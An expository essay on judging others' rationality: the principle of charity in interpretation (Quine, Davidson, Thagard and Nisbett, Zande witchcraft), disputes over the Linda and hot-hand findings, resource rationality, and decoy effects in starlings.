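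Thagard and Nisbett object to the severe rules partly on practical grounds. They think researchers should investigate whether people meet a standard of reasoning, and a rule that forbids concluding that they don't gets in the way. Such a rule also leaves no room for teaching people to reason better, since it requires treating their reasoning as already faultless. And when people's reasoning departs from a standard, that is sometimes a reason to revise the standard, which researchers will miss if they always explain the departure away.

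### Replies to Quine, Sober and Davidson

Thagard and Nisbett reply to Quine that a translator usually has plenty of other evidence. Suppose hundreds of ordinary exchanges have established which words mean "and" and "not", and then a speaker accepts both a sentence and its negation on some religious subject. Changing the translation of those words would remove this contradiction but make nonsense of the other exchanges. It may be more plausible that the speaker is inconsistent on that subject.

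One example comes from the Nuer, an East African people who say that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. Whether this is illogical depends on what "is" means. If it means identity, they break a law of logic, since if a is b then b is a. If it is used as in "dogs are animals", they do not, since it does not follow that animals are dogs.

Thagard and Nisbett expect critics to say that further study would show the Nuer are not irrational, so they turn to Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel meant to challenge the principle of contradiction, and they see no alternative to translating his German words as "and" and "not".

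Quine pointed out that in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. From "the arrow is here" one may infer "the arrow is here or the moon is cheese". Add "the arrow is not here", and it follows that the moon is cheese. Thagard and Nisbett reply that logic permits these inferences but doesn't require anyone to make them, so Hegel did not have to believe anything about the moon. They also think our beliefs form partly separate systems, so a contradiction in one need not affect the others.

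That is close to Davidson's idea of a divided mind. The two sides disagree only about cases like Hegel's, where someone knowingly accepts a contradiction in a single sentence. Davidson's view implies that Hegel did not actually believe a contradiction. Thagard and Nisbett partly support this by conceding that Hegel's notions of negation and contradiction differed from Quine's. They also say that Hegel had reasons for rejecting the principle of non-contradiction. If so, he may have contradicted himself without being irrational by any standard he accepted.

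Elliott Sober gave a different argument for charity, based on simplicity. When people reason badly, we can suppose either that something has interfered with a sound mechanism, as when tiredness makes a fluent speaker garble a sentence, or that the mechanism itself is unsound. Sober preferred the first explanation because, he argued, the great majority of people's inferences are valid. (Jonathan Cohen likewise argued that people's errors leave their underlying competence intact.) Thagard and Nisbett reply that interference is no longer the simpler explanation once the errors are regular. If people keep ignoring sample size, Sober has to suppose that something interferes whenever sample size matters. It is simpler to say that they do not know the relevant rule or cannot apply it.

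Thagard and Nisbett's reply to Davidson seems weaker where it relies on experiments. Davidson wrote in the 1970s that to understand others "we must count them right in most matters", and also that people are generally right about the mental causes of their emotions, intentions and actions. Thagard and Nisbett cite studies in which people denied being influenced by things that had influenced them and credited things that had not. These studies count against the claim about mental causes. But someone who is wrong about why she is angry still has countless true beliefs about ordinary things like where she is sitting and what the experimenter has just asked her.

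Thagard and Nisbett also say that we can understand the Nuer belief that swamp light is spirit without supposing that any of the belief system it belongs to is true. That may be right, but to know that the belief is about swamp light, we have to assume that the Nuer see swamps and lights much as we do. A more promising objection, which they take from Colin McGinn, is that we can observe which objects people causally interact with, and so can start working out their beliefs without first assuming that most of them are true. Davidson himself, in an essay published two years later, said that a belief is identified partly by its causal relations to objects.

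Stephen Stich drew the limit elsewhere, and Thagard and Nisbett quote him with approval. He thought that to describe someone in terms of beliefs is to treat him as relevantly like ourselves. Errors therefore undermine such a description only if we cannot imagine making them, and we can imagine making the one about the hospitals. This would explain why we so easily describe the beliefs of people who constantly break rules of probability. It also makes the limit depend on who is describing. We could not describe the beliefs of a creature whose mistakes were regular but very unlike ours, though others of its kind might.

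### Why choices are harder to fault

Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger for choices than for inferences. If a man adds 17 to 25 and gets 32, no desire of his could make the sum right. But many beliefs and desires might justify the Saturday drive to the office, and an observer cannot rule them all out. Limits on what the driver could work out in the time available may also excuse it. Thagard and Nisbett call the presumption of rationality "extraordinarily hard to overturn" in such cases.

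Thagard and Nisbett still reject the severe rules. When people in betting experiments pass up money, defenders of their rationality sometimes say that they were maximising amusement or self-esteem instead. That may be true, but Thagard and Nisbett ask for evidence of it beyond the bets themselves, because otherwise any choice could be defended in the same way.

The middle rule also made Thagard and Nisbett cautious about calling choices irrational. The usual standard was expected utility theory, under which a person should choose the option with the highest average value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed that people instead value outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and give them weights that do not follow the rules of probability. In 1983 psychologists were still developing that account, and Thagard and Nisbett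 accepted that the standard might need revision.

### The Azande and their witches

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported an apparent contradiction in the beliefs of the Azande of central Africa. They believed that finding witchcraft-substance in a dead man's intestines proved he was a witch, and that men inherit this substance through the male line. The members of a Zande clan all share descent through that line. So if one man has the substance, he presumably inherited it from his father, who inherited it from his own father, and so on back to an ancestor who passed it down to the whole clan.

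The Azande did not accept that whole clans were witches. Evans-Pritchard wrote that they saw the sense of the argument but had no theoretical interest in the subject, and that the situations where they expressed their belief in witchcraft did not force them to confront the problem.

A charitable translator would first reconsider the word "inherit". English speakers say that men inherit baldness without expecting every son of a bald man to be bald. If the Azande meant only that witches get the substance from their fathers, and not that all of a witch's sons have it, it does not follow that the whole clan are witches. But then they could have replied that some sons do not inherit it, and it is hard to see why Evans-Pritchard would report that they saw the sense of the argument.

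It also matters whether they failed to draw the conclusion or denied it. Someone who has never put these beliefs together has only missed an inference, but someone who accepts the premises and maintains that most of the clan are innocent has beliefs that cannot all be true. Even then, he need not believe anything of the form "p and not p". The man in Davidson's example, similarly, believes that he is bald and separately believes that he is not.

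The philosopher Peter Winch thought that Evans-Pritchard was the one who was mistaken. Winch argued that Zande ideas about witchcraft are not a theory with which the Azande try to gain a quasi-scientific understanding of the world, so a European who presses these ideas towards a contradiction has misunderstood what they are for. He also objected to Evans-Pritchard's claim that witches, as the Azande conceive them, cannot exist, because he thought that what counts as real depends on the language people use and the way of life it belongs to.

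Winch is more persuasive about the contradiction than about the existence of witches. A man who wants to know whether his neighbour is bewitching him doesn't need to work out what Zande beliefs imply about whole clans. But the Azande cut open a corpse to find out whether the dead man had been a witch, and this looks very much like checking a fact.

Steven Lukes, a social theorist, replied that some standards cannot vary between societies. If a people did not distinguish truth from falsehood, we could not agree with them about which object we were both pointing at, so we could never learn their language. If they could not see that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, they could not pass truths on to one another or reason from them. Winch had partly conceded this. He allowed that a demand for consistency limits which foreign ways of reasoning we could understand, but added that this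 demand does not determine what counts as consistent in a particular case.

Lukes's minimum resembles Davidson's, but Lukes is more explicit about what it permits. Every society must apply these standards in general, but particular beliefs or sets of beliefs can violate them. Other standards, such as what counts as a good reason for holding a belief, may be local, and an observer needs to know those too. On this view, the Azande can be inconsistent about clans and still reason well about most other things.

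Evans-Pritchard himself read the Nuer more charitably. He found that their seemingly absurd statement that a twin is a bird makes sense because they associate both twins and birds with Spirit, for different reasons, and call twins "people of the above". He took the statement to express a special relationship to God. Other things that the Nuer say support this reading, and anyone who wants to clear the Azande of inconsistency needs the same kind of evidence.

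Ernest Gellner thought that charity could make an anthropologist miss how a society works. Thagard and Nisbett report his example of the agurram, a person with a special status among the Berbers of central Morocco. People believe that God selects the agurram, but the surrounding tribesmen select him by using his services, and it is important to their society that they do. Gellner held that the concept is incoherent, because people must credit the agurram with qualities that he must not really have. A charitable interpreter who translated "agurram" as "man whom the tribesmen have chosen" would remove the contradiction, but would miss that the status depends on nobody describing it that way.

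The example shows that a charitable translation can lose something important, but it less clearly shows a contradiction. People can credit a man with a divine gift that he lacks, and an outsider who reports this describes a false belief with a social use. To show that the tribesmen's beliefs are inconsistent, we would have to show that they themselves think both that God alone chooses the agurram and that they choose him.

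One could give a similar account of the Azande. If each proof of witchcraft applied to an entire clan, it would no longer single anyone out, so not drawing that conclusion has some use (whether such a use explains why people hold their beliefs is a separate question for sociologists). Evans-Pritchard's explanation, which is simpler and already satisfies the middle rule, is that the Azande dealt with witchcraft only in the situations where it came up and didn't follow the argument through. That lets an observer call their beliefs inconsistent, but makes the inconsistency look less like a failing. Davidson noticed the general difficulty that if we explain irrationality too well, we turn it into a concealed form of rationality.

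### Charity as a way to begin

The philosopher David Henderson proposed that translators should rely on charity, the assumption that speakers are mostly right and consistent, only in the early stages of translation. A translator who has no settled vocabulary can use charity to produce a first draft of a translation manual. Once she is refining the draft, she can ascribe irrational beliefs to speakers if the evidence supports doing so. For example, Evans-Pritchard could have relied on charity to learn the Zande words for "father" and "intestine", and stopped relying on it by the time he asked about clans.

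Even in the first draft of a translation, Henderson would give charity more weight where people are most likely to be right. A speaker is probably right that there is a goat in front of him, but the translator should be less confident that he is right about the odds of twin goats three years running. Henderson argues that this weighted charity is a special case of a broader rule, which is to ascribe beliefs and practices that we can explain, whether or not they are rational. This rule is close to what Thagard and Nisbett demand.

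Davidson also described charity as an opening strategy, so he and Henderson would often proceed in the same way. But Henderson would let a translator ascribe any irrational belief she can explain, while Davidson thought that with too much irrationality there would be no belief left to explain. A translator who reached that point would have a manual that ascribed many bizarre and unconnected beliefs, and she would have good reason to start again whether Henderson or Davidson was right.

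An interpreter could also point out an apparent inconsistency to the speaker and see how he responds. Dagfinn Føllesdal holds that people are not always rational but tend to correct themselves when someone points out the lapse in terms they understand. If the speaker changes his mind, he evidently shares the standard, and the translation was probably sound. If he sees the point but does nothing, as Evans-Pritchard says of the Azande, his response is harder to interpret. He may not care about consistency on that subject, or the interpreter may still have mistranslated a word.

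### Whether ordinary people are charitable

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether interpreters should be charitable, but Madsen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people are. They recruited 250 people online and analysed the answers of 232. Each participant read six short dialogues containing a doubtful kind of argument, such as a slippery slope. About half rated how convinced they now were of the conclusion, from 0 to 100, and the rest rated how convinced a character in the dialogue should now be. The average ratings were 46 for themselves and 47 for the character. In four more dialogues, a friend or enemy who was either a doctor or a musician vouched for a made-up medical product. The average ratings there were 49 for themselves and 48 for the character.

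Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Madsen and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The pooled ratings favoured a difference that was at most small over a larger one, by a factor of about 27 for the doubtful arguments and 23 for the medical product. For single dialogues the evidence was sometimes much weaker, with a factor as low as 2.

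Participants rated how convinced a character should be, so someone who thinks most people are fools can still answer "moderately". The ratings suggest that people hold others to the same standard as themselves, but not that they expect others to meet it.

A second experiment asked what other people would actually think. A hundred British participants rated the expertise and trustworthiness of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition. They also guessed how a staunch supporter would rate each man. Then they judged how appropriate a policy would be if the politician backed it, for themselves and again for the supporter. Madsen and colleagues used a Bayesian model to predict these judgements from the ratings of expertise and trustworthiness:

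| Politician | Whose view | Model's prediction | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Own | 47 | 51 |
| Sunak | Supporter's | 72 | 81 |
| Starmer | Own | 53 | 65 |
| Starmer | Supporter's | 73 | 80 |

The model's predictions were too low every time, but they followed the same pattern as the answers. Madsen and colleagues take this to suggest that people expect supporters to reason the way they themselves do, but from different starting points. The participants may simply have assumed, though, that a staunch supporter likes whatever his leader likes. The researchers also caution against extending their results to real life, since participants read arguments on a screen and had nothing at stake.

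People often presume less rationality in others when they argue about politics. The post *In Defense of Epistemic Empathy* reports that descriptions of others as "crazy", "stupid" or "fools" have risen steeply since the 1990s, and argues that these judgments usually rest on poor evidence. People often decide that their opponents have no good reasons because the opponents could not produce any in conversation. But conversation depends on shared assumptions, so someone who believes in human-caused climate change would probably also do badly if they had five minutes to persuade an open-minded taxi driver who trusts none of the same sources.

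Many people who use these words already understand their opponents, so neither Quine's rule nor Davidson's argument would stop them. Thagard and Nisbett thought that assuming too much rationality could also do harm, because if we believe that others reason perfectly, we will attribute our disagreements to their self-interest and regard them as immoral when they have only made a mistake.

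## The standard that the behaviour is said to break

An observer can understand someone's beliefs and aims correctly and still be wrong to call the person irrational. The observer may be applying a rule that doesn't fit what the person was doing, or may be mistaken about what the rule requires. Critics have raised these objections to two of the best-known studies of human reasoning, one about Linda the bank teller and one about basketball.

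Samuels and Stich (2004), in *Rationality and Psychology*, note that psychologists who report reasoning errors rarely spell out a theory of rationality. Most seem to assume what the philosopher Edward Stein calls the Standard Picture, on which being rational means reasoning by principles based on the rules of logic, probability theory and so on. A rule such as P(A and B) ≤ P(A) only relates numbers to one another. To criticise someone, we also need a principle about what people ought to think, such as Stein's principle that one ought not to think A less probable than A and B together, and evidence that the person did think this.

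### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman told participants that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, and as a student she had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she was a bank teller, and another was that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Samuels and Stich report that 89 per cent of participants with no background in statistics ranked the second statement as more probable than the first. So did 85 per cent of a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford Business School.

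Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Resemblance is often a good guide to probability, but an extra detail can never make a description more probable, even when it makes the description fit someone better.

Participants who saw "bank teller" in the same list as "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may, however, have taken it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Similarly, when a menu offers "soup" and "soup with bread", we assume that the plain soup comes without bread. Suppose that of 1,000 women like Linda, ten are bank tellers and eight of those ten are feminists. Then a feminist bank teller is less probable than a bank teller (0.8 per cent against 1 per cent) but more probable than a bank teller who isn't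 a feminist (0.2 per cent). Someone who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists was therefore right to rank the feminist bank teller higher.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper tested whether people make this error because they take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not active in the feminist movement. They changed the statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. With the new wording, 57 per cent still thought the feminist bank teller more probable, against 85 per cent of those who had compared only the two original statements. That reading therefore probably explains some of the errors, but most people still made the error when the wording ruled that reading out.

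Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) focused on the word "probable", which in everyday English can also mean plausible or believable. They argued that participants had good reason to read it that way. People normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a purpose, but if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant to the comparison, because a feminist bank teller can't be more probable than a bank teller whatever Linda is like. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people to paraphrase the question, many used words with no mathematical meaning.

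Tversky and Kahneman also asked people, without using the word "probable", which of the two statements they would bet on if they could win $10, and 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. A bet pays out only if the statement is true, however plausible it sounds, so the meaning of "probable" does not easily explain this result. But the result does not exclude the menu reading, and the bet was hypothetical.

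Asking about numbers makes a much bigger difference. Samuels and Stich (2015), in *Irrationality: Philosophical Aspects*, describe a version in which participants read that 100 people fit Linda's description, then say how many are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. The share making the error falls from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

This result fits two different accounts. "How many" has only a mathematical meaning, so people who seemed to make an error in the original version may have answered a different question. Or perhaps they did make an error, and thinking about 100 women helps people see that the feminist bank tellers are among the bank tellers. Evolutionary psychologists favour a version of the second account, in which our ancestors encountered probabilities as frequencies and our minds handle them best in that form. If so, people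 were wrong about Linda even though they can get the answer right.

Hertwig and Kahneman later ran joint experiments, published in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. One point in dispute was the word "and". Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together, as when someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party. The experiments showed that, with some wordings, people still make the error when asked "how many".

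A question put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School raises a similar problem. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if we know nothing about the person's symptoms? Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and the one who is ill will test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. Samuels and Stich report that only 18 per cent of those asked gave an answer close to this, while 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

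Doctors who answer 95 per cent are usually said to have ignored how rare the disease is. But 95 per cent is also the right answer for someone who thinks that a "false positive rate of 5 per cent" means that 5 per cent of positive results are false. A doctor who thinks this has misunderstood a technical term, which is worrying, but her reasoning may be fine. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby used a version that asked about numbers of people, 76 per cent of the answers were correct. Their version also explained that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, which rules out the misunderstanding. The improvement may have come partly from that explanation and partly from the use of whole numbers.

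Nobody in these disputes doubts the rules of probability. They disagree about how many participants were answering a question to which the rule applied.

### The hot hand

Basketball fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky called this belief "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". In their main experiment, 26 players from Cornell University's teams took shots from a distance at which they would make about half. Nearly all of them took 100 shots. On average, players made 49 per cent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 per cent after three or more misses. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

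Here the standard was right. If past shots make no difference to the next, it is a mistake to think that they do. Gilovich and his colleagues were wrong about what shots with no hot hand would look like. They expected a player whose chances never changed to do equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this is false for any finite run of shots.

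Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. Someone flips the coin three times, looks at each flip that comes straight after a head, and works out what proportion of those flips were heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
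| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In two of the sequences no flip follows a head, so there is no proportion to work out. The average over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12,

which is less than a half. Yet the coin has no memory. Taken together, the six sequences contain eight flips that follow a head, and four of those are heads, exactly half. The average comes out lower because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH contributes two heads after heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes a single tail.

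The same thing happens in longer sequences. When a head follows a head, it also makes the next flip one that follows a head, so heads tend to share their sequence's proportion with other flips. A tail is more likely to have a sequence's proportion to itself. *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) derives a formula for the expected proportion after a single head in n flips, where p is the chance of heads:

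p / (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)) − (1 − p) / (n − 1).

With p = 1/2 and n = 3 this is 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, as in the table. With 100 flips it is about 0.495, so the bias is almost gone. But the bias is much larger after streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that in 100 flips the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is about 35 per cent.

Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that a player in the basketball experiment who took 100 shots, each with an even chance of going in, would be expected to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Cornell's players did 3 points better after hits on average. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's number of shots and success rate, the average difference rose to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. Nineteen of the 25 players for whom they could calculate a difference did better after hits. For comparison, the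 gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points.

Miller and Sanjurjo checked this with a method that avoids the bias. They shuffled each player's hits and misses, which removes any real streaks but keeps the number of hits the same, and compared the actual sequence with the shuffled ones. This also gave significant evidence of a hot hand.

It is less clear how many players have a hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the Cornell data and found that most of the evidence came from one player, known as Shooter 109. He began by missing nine shots in a row, and soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, missed 15 out of 18, then made 16 in a row. After Ritzwoller and Romano corrected for testing 26 players, he was the only one whose shots consistently differed from chance. Without him, only one of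 their eight tests on the whole group remained significant, though it was the one Miller and Sanjurjo rely on, which compares shots after three hits with shots after three misses.

Ritzwoller and Romano suppose that half of all players shoot about 4 percentage points better after three hits and 4 points worse after three misses, which they consider a generous estimate. None of the four controlled shooting experiments they examined was large enough to detect this reliably, so they don't conclude that other players lack a hot hand.

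Game data add another complication, because a player who has made several shots may face tougher defenders or try harder shots. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, estimated the difficulty of each shot in two NBA seasons from details such as the distance to the basket and to the nearest defender. At least 24 of the 153 players they tested did better than expected after making shots, and the probability of getting so many by chance was less than one in a million. But the average player did 1.4 percentage points worse than expected after one successful shot and 2.7 worse after three. They also note that a player may have a good run because he is exploiting a weak opponent, which is not what most fans mean by a hot hand.

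The original charge was that any belief in the hot hand is an illusion, and the corrected data refute it. A narrower charge, that fans think the effect is bigger than it is, remains open. Gilovich and his colleagues asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61 per cent after a hit and 42 per cent after a miss. That gap of 19 points can't be compared directly with the corrected 13, because the fans were asked about a single hit or miss and the 13 points are for streaks of three. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015) accepts that fans greatly overrate the effect. Miller and Sanjurjo think the evidence doesn't clearly show this. They cite an experiment in which semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much they improved after three hits. The players hadn't watched their teammates shoot in the experiment,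 but their rankings agreed quite well with the results.

A belief can also be true and still be irrational. The 2015 post accepts another of the original findings, that people see a hot hand even in random sequences. A fan who would have believed in the hot hand whatever the players did has not responded well to the evidence, and Miller and Sanjurjo's correction does not change that. But to call a fan irrational on these grounds, we would have to show that the belief came from this tendency to see streaks everywhere, and not from years of watching players who really were streaky.

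### Where standards come from

Miller and Sanjurjo report that nearly everyone they asked, including researchers, thought the proportion of heads after heads should be a half on average, and many were strongly convinced of it. If almost everybody shares an intuition about what to expect, it is fair to ask why a mathematical rule should take precedence over it.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen thought that the authority of such rules comes from human intuition in the first place. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, quotes him as holding that a normative theory "must be based ultimately on the data of human intuition". Cohen's argument, which he published in 1981, runs roughly as follows:

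1. We cannot justify our most basic rules of reasoning by reasoning from something more basic.
2. We therefore justify them by seeing how well they fit our intuitions about particular inferences. Where a rule and an intuition conflict, we adjust one or the other until they agree, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to work from the same intuitions.
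4. So the rules people ought to follow are the rules that make up this ability.
5. So when people break the rules, something must have interfered with the ability, which is itself in order.

Cohen borrowed the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics, where competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance is what she actually says, including her slips. English grammar consists only of what English speakers know, so it would be odd to say that they are all wrong about it. Cohen thought it equally odd to say that people in general are wrong about how to reason.

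This is persuasive for the rule in Linda's case. Most people who hear that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller see the point at once, without having to be persuaded to accept a new rule. But Tversky and Kahneman also showed people two arguments and asked which was more convincing. One was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles an active feminist more than a bank teller. Sixty-five per cent preferred the argument from resemblance. They had the right rule in front of them, so it is harder to attribute their choice to a lapse of attention.

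The gambler's fallacy causes more trouble for Cohen. Someone who commits it believes that after five tails in a row, a fair coin is more likely to come up heads. Rysiew argues that this belief is probably in reflective equilibrium for most people, because they find the inference compelling and would also accept a general principle that luck evens out. Cohen's account would then seem to count the fallacy as correct reasoning.

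The usual remedy is to base the standard on the considered judgements of experts, who have taken statistics and the study of human error into account. Rysiew calls this expert wide reflective equilibrium. It avoids endorsing the gambler's fallacy, but it also removes the link between the standard and everyone's underlying ability, on which Cohen's argument depends. Experts reach their judgements after long study, so there is no reason to expect everyone's underlying ability to match them. As Rysiew points out, people who recognise the gambler's fallacy as a fallacy may have learned this from a teacher. Their recognising it does not show that everyone else has known the rule all along.

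Cohen can still say that teachers and experts have to appeal to intuition at some point. We believe that the answer for three flips is 5/12 because we can check each row of the table and each row looks right. That seems true, and it saves the first half of his argument. But the intuitions that support the standard are about small steps, such as what proportion of one flip is heads, and they can overrule a strong intuition about the whole problem. So a standard can be based on human intuition even when most people's intuitions about a question violate it.

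Standards can therefore improve, and an observer's own may be out of date. Experts accepted the 1985 conclusion about the hot hand for three decades, until a proof showed that they had misapplied a rule. In other cases it is unclear which rule applies. Gigerenzer argues that there are often several ways to apply statistics to a problem, and that these may give different answers or none. Someone who calls a person irrational for giving the wrong answer then has to defend the choice of method as well as the calculation.

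Teaching has limits, too, since most of the decision-science students at Stanford broke the relevant rule of probability even though they knew it. Cohen would call this a failure of performance, and here he seems to be right. But the same error may be a gap in competence in someone who has not learned the rule.

### The cost of thinking

Under the Standard Picture, an answer is rational if it follows rules that take no account of time or effort. A perfect reasoner would work out every consequence of every belief, but no person has time to do that. Gigerenzer and his collaborators have proposed a standard they call ecological rationality, under which a method is rational if it is accurate and efficient at the sorts of task that mattered in the environments in which we evolved. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) proposed a standard that weighs accuracy against effort directly.

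Resource rationality is the view that the best strategy is the one that maximises expected benefit minus the expected cost of thinking. If H is the set of strategies a person is able to use, she should use the strategy h in H for which

E[benefit of h] − E[cost of h]

is greatest. The cost includes time and effort and whatever else she could have done with them. This is close to what Stuart Russell called bounded optimality in computer programs. She doesn't have to calculate any of this herself, which is just as well, since working out the best strategy would be costly too. She may have reached it by trial and error.

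Suppose a woman is booking a flight. Checking one website takes her ten minutes. The more websites she checks, the cheaper the fare she can expect to find:

| Websites | Average fare | Time | Total if her time is free | Total at 20p a minute | Total at £1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £80 | 10 minutes | £80 | £82 | £90 |
| 3 | £72 | 30 minutes | £72 | £78 | £102 |
| 10 | £69 | 100 minutes | £69 | £89 | £169 |

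If she values her time at 20p a minute, she should check three websites. She will often miss the cheapest fare, and a friend who finds it later may think she was careless, but checking all ten would have cost her more than it saved.

The table also shows why some people distrust this standard. Each row is the best choice in one of the last three columns, so whatever the woman does, a defender can pick a value for her time that makes it optimal. If the defender can set the cost of thinking at any level, resource rationality excuses everybody, as the strictest form of charity does.

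We can solve this by fixing the cost before we look at the behaviour to be explained. We might estimate what the woman's time is worth to her from how much extra she pays for a taxi when a bus would take longer. If this comes to 20p a minute, the theory predicts that she will check three websites for this flight. If she is booking for a party of ten, every fare in the table is ten times higher and the totals at 20p a minute are £802, £726 and £710, so the theory predicts that she will check all ten websites. If she still checks only one, the cost of her time doesn't explain it.

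Psychologists have tested whether people are overconfident because careful thought isn't worth the effort. In the studies that Samuels and Stich describe, people answered hard questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and said how sure they were. When they said they were 100 per cent sure, they were right only about 80 per cent of the time. If they had been saving effort, a reward for accuracy should have reduced their overconfidence, but offers of money and even bottles of champagne made no significant difference.

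A defender can reply that people had no better strategy, however much they wanted the champagne. The definition allows this reply because it covers only the strategies in H. But the excuse is now that people don't know how to do better, rather than that careful thought takes too much effort, and this new excuse needs its own evidence. If a short course cured overconfidence, that would suggest that people had lacked a method. If people could already do better when the questions came in a different form, it would be harder to argue that they lacked the ability.

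We can test Linda's case in the same way. Judging by resemblance is quick and usually works, and participants gained nothing from a correct answer, so it might have been reasonable for them not to think any harder. If so, fewer people should make the error when they can win a substantial sum, even with the same wording, and more should make it when they are short of time. If neither money nor time mattered, saving effort would be a poor explanation. People do much better when researchers ask "how many", but this doesn't settle the matter, because the new wording may make the right answer easier to find or may just make the question clearer.

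Even if this kind of defence succeeds, the answer about Linda is still wrong. Someone who understands both statements and the word "probable", yet ranks "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", has broken a rule of probability, whether or not avoiding the error was worth the effort. When we apply resource rationality, we assess the strategy that produced the answer, much as we might judge the absent-minded driver by his routine.

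## Context sensitivity and apparent inconsistency

The woman booking a flight should check three websites when she travels alone and ten when she books for a group of ten. A friend who doesn't know about the group might think she is inconsistent, because one day she accepts a higher fare and the next day she searches for the cheapest. Once he learns how many people are travelling, he has a rational explanation for the difference.

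Context sensitivity is a change in behaviour when the circumstances change. The size of the party is relevant to the woman's search because it changes how much she can save. Suppose she also checks ten websites whenever the first one has a green background, although the colour has no bearing on fares. She may have drawn a silly conclusion from the colour, which would be irrational, or it may affect her without giving her a reason to search more, much as a trivial change in a prompt can alter a language model's answer. Her friend sees only that she searches harder on some days than on others. He has to find out what she is responding to, and then decide whether it is relevant to the choice.

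### When an extra option should make no difference

Independence from irrelevant alternatives is the condition that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a worse option is also available. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes two versions of this condition for choosers who do not always pick the same option. The constant-ratio rule requires the ratio of choices between the two original options to stay the same when a worse one is added. Regularity is weaker and requires only that adding an option does not increase any existing option's share of choices.

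Suppose a café customer orders 100 drinks from a menu of tea and coffee, and another 100 after the café adds cocoa, which she likes least:

| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | Constant-ratio rule | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cocoa | 60 | 40 | – | – | – |
| With cocoa | 54 | 36 | 10 | satisfied | satisfied |
| With cocoa | 50 | 40 | 10 | violated | satisfied |
| With cocoa | 42 | 48 | 10 | violated | violated |

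In the last row, she orders coffee more often when cocoa is added. That is odd if each drink has a fixed value for her, since adding cocoa should then either reduce her coffee orders or leave them unchanged. People violate these conditions, and marketers exploit this by adding a decoy, an inferior option that makes one of the others look better.

The conditions apply only if the chooser and the options stay the same in other respects. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences seem circular, which would violate transitivity, but they changed because she was no longer hungry. They also describe a guest who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, but takes an apple when there are equal numbers of both. He may prefer apples in both cases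 but leave the last one because taking it would be rude.

### Starlings and decoys

Several experiments had suggested that decoys affect animals too. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that some of these animals were more like the diner. Experimenters can describe a choice to a person, but an animal has to learn about each option by trying it, which usually means eating. Animals trained with different decoys may therefore not be equally hungry.

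They tested this on starlings, which pecked coloured keys for food:

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quicker reward | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The last column includes the 60 seconds between trials. Starlings' preferences depend heavily on food per second of delay, so both decoys should have been unattractive. But the slow decoy gives four times as much food per minute as the small one, so birds that train with it end up better fed.

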